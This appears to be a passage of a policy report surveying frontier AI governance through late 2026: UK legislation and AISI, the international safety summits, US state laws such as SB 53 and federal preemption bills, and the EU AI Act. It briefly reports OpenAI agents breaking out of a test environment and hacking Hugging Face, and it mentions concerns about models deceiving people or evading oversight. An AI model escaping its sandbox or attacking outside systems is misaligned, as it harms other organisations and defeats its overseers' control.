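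Britain has legislated less, despite promising more. Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that there was still no bill more than a year after the party took office. In the autumn of 2026 Narayan said that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also misses the main problem, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the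 leading models and can train them outside Britain. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said that the safeguards Narayan promised later that autumn included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and listed ten gaps in the law around that work. Several correspond to steps in testing a model. No statute gives the state access to models, requires independent checks of a company's safety claims or evidence of safety before release, or lets anyone halt deployment. Companies also don't have to report incidents. The other gaps concern undefined limits on acceptable harm, weak controls on how companies train and use models internally, irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

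The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two bodies apart seems sensible, because a company might be less willing to show AISI its model without safeguards if AISI could also ban it, and because AISI would keep its role as a technical adviser. But a British statute could only make testing a condition of doing business in Britain, and a company could respond by launching there late or not at all.

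Less than two weeks later, AISI gave its own warning in a letter to the prime minister. Burnham read parts of it to MPs on 30 November and had the institute publish it. The institute's experts noted that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the experts believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

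This partly supports Habryka, who doubted that governments would adopt tests robust enough to catch a deceptive model. The letter was about general safety techniques, so it doesn't show that AISI's own tests fail. Still, AISI is one of the world's best-funded government testers, and its experts couldn't vouch for the methods meant to keep future models under control.

Burnham responded to the letter by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency. His government's budget had also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, though AISI will get only part of that. AISI can warn of danger, but it can't order companies to act. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered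 them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but they remained legally free to decline.

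## Did the safety summits lead to lasting cooperation?

Burnham's plan for the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, revived an older British ambition. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Some people hoped only that it would become a regular meeting, while others hoped for a treaty.

The governments promised fairly little. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU resolved to keep talking, to support a network of scientists studying frontier AI, and to meet again in 2024. South Korea and France would host the next two summits, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).

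Others wanted new institutions. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. TechCentral reported that in September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, suggested a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but makes no rules. When the declaration came out, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

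On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They thought it gave the big AI companies too much influence and focused too much on remote risks. Four days earlier Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understood yet.

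### Four declarations

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | What it said of catastrophic risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park,** November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No |
| **Seoul,** May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, a ministerial statement and a set of company commitments | 10 countries and the EU (declaration); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies. China did not sign the ministers' text | Severe risks, including help with biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | No |
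| **Paris,** February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused | Praise for earlier work on safety, but nothing on catastrophe | No |
| **New Delhi,** February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | General language on secure and trusted AI | No |

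At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which was more than most pessimists would have expected. But the declaration required very little of them. Governments would act "as appropriate", their policies could differ with national circumstances, and they should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. The next day, a smaller group backed safety testing of frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western companies in that group, but not China.

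The Seoul summit was much more detailed, mainly because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Zhipu is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, so the signatories extended well beyond the Western firms that had dominated Bletchley.

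Each company promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to make someone internally accountable for these commitments and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, were involved. They had until the Paris summit to publish their plans.

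The companies made more demanding promises than any government made at any of the four summits. But the companies set their own thresholds, nobody could penalise a company that broke its promises, and compliance was uneven.

### From catastrophe to opportunity

France called its meeting the AI *Action* Summit, and India called the next one the AI *Impact* Summit. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, as Stan recalled in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). The United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

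Britain refused for almost the opposite reason. Its government said that the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. (Critics suspected that Britain mostly wanted to stay on good terms with the new American administration, which the government denied.)

Vance's speech was part of a wider shift. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) described how the leaders of seven rich democracies, meeting that June, mostly talked about growth, competitiveness and getting governments to adopt AI faster. Shamir and Khullar suggested that rapid progress in AI may itself have caused the shift, because countries saw more to gain and began competing for it. If so, this counts against Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten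 as capabilities rose.

Poorer countries also had their own reasons to discuss something other than catastrophe. When a government's citizens lack computers and AI handles their languages badly, access to AI can easily seem more urgent than restraining it. In November 2025 South Africa hosted a G20 summit, which the United States did not attend. The summit's declaration treated AI mainly as a means of development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

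The United States and Britain signed again at New Delhi, but the text contained much less about danger. Governments have kept meeting, as predicted, but the prediction that they would keep the meetings focused on safety failed within fifteen months of Bletchley.

### What outlasted the meetings

The hope for shared science was better fulfilled. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, leads the report's team of about 100 experts, and some 30 countries nominate members to an advisory panel. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The reports cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks this creates and how well the known safeguards work.

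This is close to what von der Leyen had suggested. A minister who reads the report does not have to rely on companies or activists for an account of the risks. But its writers deliberately recommend no policies. They depend on published research and on what companies choose to disclose, and they have no right to inspect a model.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can speak for far more of the world than the countries at Bletchley could. Its remit excludes military AI but covers much more than catastrophic risks. One of its papers stressed the value of testing models in local languages, and panel member Vukosi Marivate said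 models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and campaigners about how to regulate AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a debate on AI. The Dialogue lets those countries state their views, but it can't make rules for the two countries where companies build nearly all the frontier models.

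### Safety returns

Diplomats returned to the subject of catastrophic risk in the autumn of 2026, mostly outside the original series of summits. The Associated Press reported that on 23 September Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about the technology they were building. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

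At that month's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had reportedly signed it (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

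On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. He wanted credible outside evaluations of powerful models, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other.

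It was an appeal rather than an agreement. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing, and the hosts named no donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build AI capacity. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see it through.

Two leaders at Bridgetown had more practical ideas about enforcement, neither of which requires a treaty. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thought that governments should be able to require an off switch in the AI systems they buy. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had launched a "Paris Call for AI Security", signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Barbados is too small a customer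 to change how a company builds its models, but a large group of countries making the same demand might be able to.

### The road to Manchester

Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the heart of Britain's year in charge of the G20. His model was the financial crisis of 2008, when, he said, small G20 working groups settled on principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported. By 30 November the plan had a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four guardrails, which Downing Street set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

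- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The last of these is too vague to enforce. Incident reports and independent checks could become real rules, but Burnham is asking the world for things that British law doesn't yet require of AI developers. Human control is the hardest to guarantee, as AISI had just warned him.

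The G20 has also been moving in the other direction under American leadership. In September its ministers met in North Carolina and endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Every member, including China and Russia, backed these non-binding guidelines, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The guidelines favour light-touch regulation and discourage new regulators for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes in the ministers' wider statement, including skills, intellectual property and supply chains, but none devoted to safety.

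The G20 ministers wanted any new regulation to focus on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". That wording leaves Burnham a little room to argue that an AI able to improve itself beyond human control qualifies.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, so as of 4 December they had not considered the Carolina Principles, which the ministers had sent them to adopt. AISI planned to publish proposals for international standards before the meeting. The proposals may get little support there, because President Trump, according to the Associated Press, said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

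The next summit in the original series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers rather than heads of government, and Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants to keep regulation minimal, according to Keystone-SDA's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. In a motion, members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre and to aim for results that others can verify. Gerhard Andrey, one of those members, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government had hesitated at first but now supported the motion. Safety could therefore return to the main series too. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027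 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The summits have achieved least for those who hoped for a binding agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it came from separate negotiations and mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign his compact in Manchester in November 2027. It will have to compete for their time with other British priorities, probably including debt and international finance, as an official said in *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to the text. Even then, the G20 could not compel its members to follow the compact, and AI companies would be legally bound by it only where governments had written it into national law.

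## Did American lawmakers regulate frontier AI?

Most of the companies that Burnham wants to bind are American, so Congress and California have more power over them than the G20 does. What these lawmakers did is also a good test of Barnett's prediction that rules would tighten. By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Three states had, but their laws require much less than the bill that started the debate.

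### Fifteen months of federal reporting

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to study AI or write guidance on it, but one part required developers to report to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share its safety test results. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological data.

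The order required companies to inform the government, but it gave officials no power to stop a release, even if a test result was alarming. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Congress had not written any of the reporting duties into law, so they ended with the order.

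The order's compute threshold remained in use after the order ended. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, most state bills still use the threshold as their reference point, and negotiators of the EU's AI law used it as a benchmark.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and modified versions of those models if the extra training cost at least $10 million.

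Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

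The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or serious damage, or threatened public safety. The fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, were among the bill's supporters and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They expected it to hold companies to the safety testing they had already promised to do. OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought it would discourage companies from sharing their models openly, because they could be held responsible for what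 other people did with the models and could not switch off copies on other people's computers.

These fears had some basis. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The EU's negotiators had never considered a mandatory shutdown or duties for computing companies.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. Newsom's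 point about small models is a good one, but it is an argument for a broader law. The law he signed a year later also applied only to very large models, and it reserved its heaviest duties for rich companies.

### A weaker law, then two more

State regulation of frontier AI survived the veto, although there had been decent grounds for thinking it was finished. Newsom had asked a group of researchers to advise him on what to do instead. The Internet Governance Project, in a March 2025 review that was hostile to regulating models at all, correctly saw their draft as a step back from the "more panicky approaches" of 2023. But the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which gave Senator Scott Wiener a way to try again. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*,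 announced that he was rewriting another bill, SB 53, to follow the recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and the people who had predicted a weaker law were right.

SB 53 lets large developers decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but they must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities and the results of the developer's risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This is useful because a company can run a dangerous model for months before selling it.

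The law dropped the shutdown requirement, the checks on customers of computing clusters, and the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. Legislators added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Late changes also narrowed the range of employees the law protects for reporting dangers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

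New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that made it much more like California's law. It gives developers less time to report incidents than SB 53 does and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers.

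| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| **Developers with the main duties** | Any developer of a covered model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
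| **Ability to shut a model down** | Compulsory | Not required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |
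| **Start** | Never (vetoed) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois went further than California in 2026 with SB 315. Its rules on safety plans are similar to California's and its reporting deadlines are the same, but it also requires independent audits every year from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first in the country. In February 2026 Wiener had predicted that audits might return in California once Newsom left office.

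Two California bills from 2025 aimed to ensure that competent people do these audits, though neither became law that year. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. This protection could have been risky, because a lenient certifier would attract more customers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

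The state laws partly support Barnett's prediction. They are weaker than SB 1047, the bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. But no state had a law of this kind before 2025, and Illinois has now revived one of SB 1047's toughest parts. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

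### SB 53 in its first year

In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for stricter rules, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The memo pointed out the law's main problem, which is that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. It has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The memo also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

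An early dispute went much as the memo had predicted. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the company's framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune.

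The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing California's laws. But the dispute shows a weakness in any law that holds companies to their own promises, because a vague promise is harder to break. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that its next framework should promise less.

It's also hard for outsiders to know who has to comply. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch that put only three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The list is probably too short, since companies seldom reveal how much computing power they used for their newest models, but if it were complete, the law would not cover Anthropic or Google at all. Compute is therefore a less convenient test than it looked in 2023, at least for anyone outside the company.

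Incident reports are even less visible. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet launched its reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials can share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government. Some secrecy is sensible because a report might describe a security hole that nobody has fixed. The law requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, but until then the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

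In July 2026, in the worst known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't apply. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the threshold for that is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in to another company's servers may not meet either condition.

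Wiener called the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to close it, Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to make developers monitor models for attempts, during training and testing, to get past another organisation's security. This was quite a change for a company that had fought SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53.

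SB 53 also counts it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. This is only a small step towards the rules on deception that Barnett forecast. A duty to report deception is much weaker than a duty to look for it, because a developer that doesn't look will find little to report.

The fullest study of the law so far is sympathetic to it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, see SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act too soon, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they may act too late, so the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. Yet in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed it, the study still treated some very basic matters as choices for California to make. These included which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks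 should be, and how officials should sort through reports of incidents. It also concluded that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. (Several contributors have since moved to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.)

Nothing suggests that SB 53 drove developers out of California or slowed them down. OpenAI and Anthropic released several of their most capable models while it was in force, and OpenAI asked for a stricter version, which it probably wouldn't have done if the law were crippling it. This doesn't refute OpenAI's 2024 prediction, which was about a bill that had compulsory shutdowns, audits and much larger fines, and that never took effect.

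### The fight over preemption

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to preempt them, which means overriding them with federal law. Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot build one product for fifty sets of rules, and that the resulting delays would help China. Opponents don't want to lose the only existing protections in exchange for federal rules that may never come.

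In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws money from a $42.5 billion programme for building broadband networks. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected too.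 The president can put pressure on states, but he can't repeal their laws. The authority to preempt them ultimately lies with Congress, as the policy analyst Neil Chilson said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its budget at the time. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

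Obernolte and Trahan then split it up and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with four other sponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

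The state laws still stand. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three states have such similar requirements. A developer that writes one careful safety plan can probably use most of it in all three. But delay makes preemption harder, because each new state law adds another group of local politicians whom Congress would offend by overriding it.

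### An accord without penalties

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported.

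The accord calls for an external auditor, which SB 53 does not require, but it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The lawyer Jonathan Tam groups it with the administration's other industry-led safeguards and notes that the mandatory versions before Congress have not yet become law.

| Bill or proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
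| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers of advanced AI maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy it |

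The proposals in Congress go much further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would give an American official the power to halt dangerous development, a power that Britain's AISI lacks. The shutdown requirement, one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, had disappeared from state bills but now has sponsors from both parties in Congress. Republican support also makes it harder to describe such measures as the project of a few Californian activists. But bills are easy to introduce in the American system. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, when Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

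### What the election changed

From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They can also make executives testify under oath, which may be the quickest way to find out what AI companies know about their models.

Passing a law is still difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. Trump can then veto it, and on election night he posted a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives.

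Democrats could get around a veto by putting AI rules or more money for the federal testing centre into a defence or budget bill that Trump needs. They could also start with measures that many Republicans already support, which Wiblin suggests might include whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. He doubts that this will be enough, and thinks it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. Democrats also have to agree among themselves, and some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

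Trump can't veto state laws, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. They now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. But in September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, because the three lawmakers thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

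## Did Europe's rules for the most capable models survive?

The European Union had already seen AI develop faster than its lawmakers could respond. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by what people use it for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire or lend to. Most other uses would face few rules or none. This approach suited software with a single purpose, but the same large language model can write a wedding speech, screen job applicants or look for security flaws in a bank's network, and its developer may never know how it is being used.

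Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* describes an early approach that would have made developers of general-purpose systems list the risky ways customers might use them and give those customers the information they needed to comply. Most of the burden would still have fallen on customers. The approach would also have done little about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the danger would exist before any business had chosen a use for the model. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, general-purpose systems became hard for negotiators to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for developers of what were then called "foundation models".

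### Three forecasts from 2023

That November, France and Germany asked negotiators to drop these duties, and Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early. France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, as Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself. Despite the word "mandatory", the codes would have bound only companies that signed them, with no penalties at first, as The Decoder explained in *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

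Some observers expected the three governments to get their way. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that statutory rules for these models would not win the necessary majority among member states. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, recalled that on the day the meeting broke up he would have given the deal a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, warned the three governments not to undermine the law by giving in to the industry.

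Some also predicted that strict rules would ruin developers or drive them away. France and Germany said that Mistral, a French start-up, would suffer. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that European start-ups feared the law would in effect "kill" them. Sam Altman had said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he took this back within days.

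Others thought that any such law would be obsolete on arrival, and Rishi Sunak's case for not rushing to regulate came close to this.

### A law with a voluntary code

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

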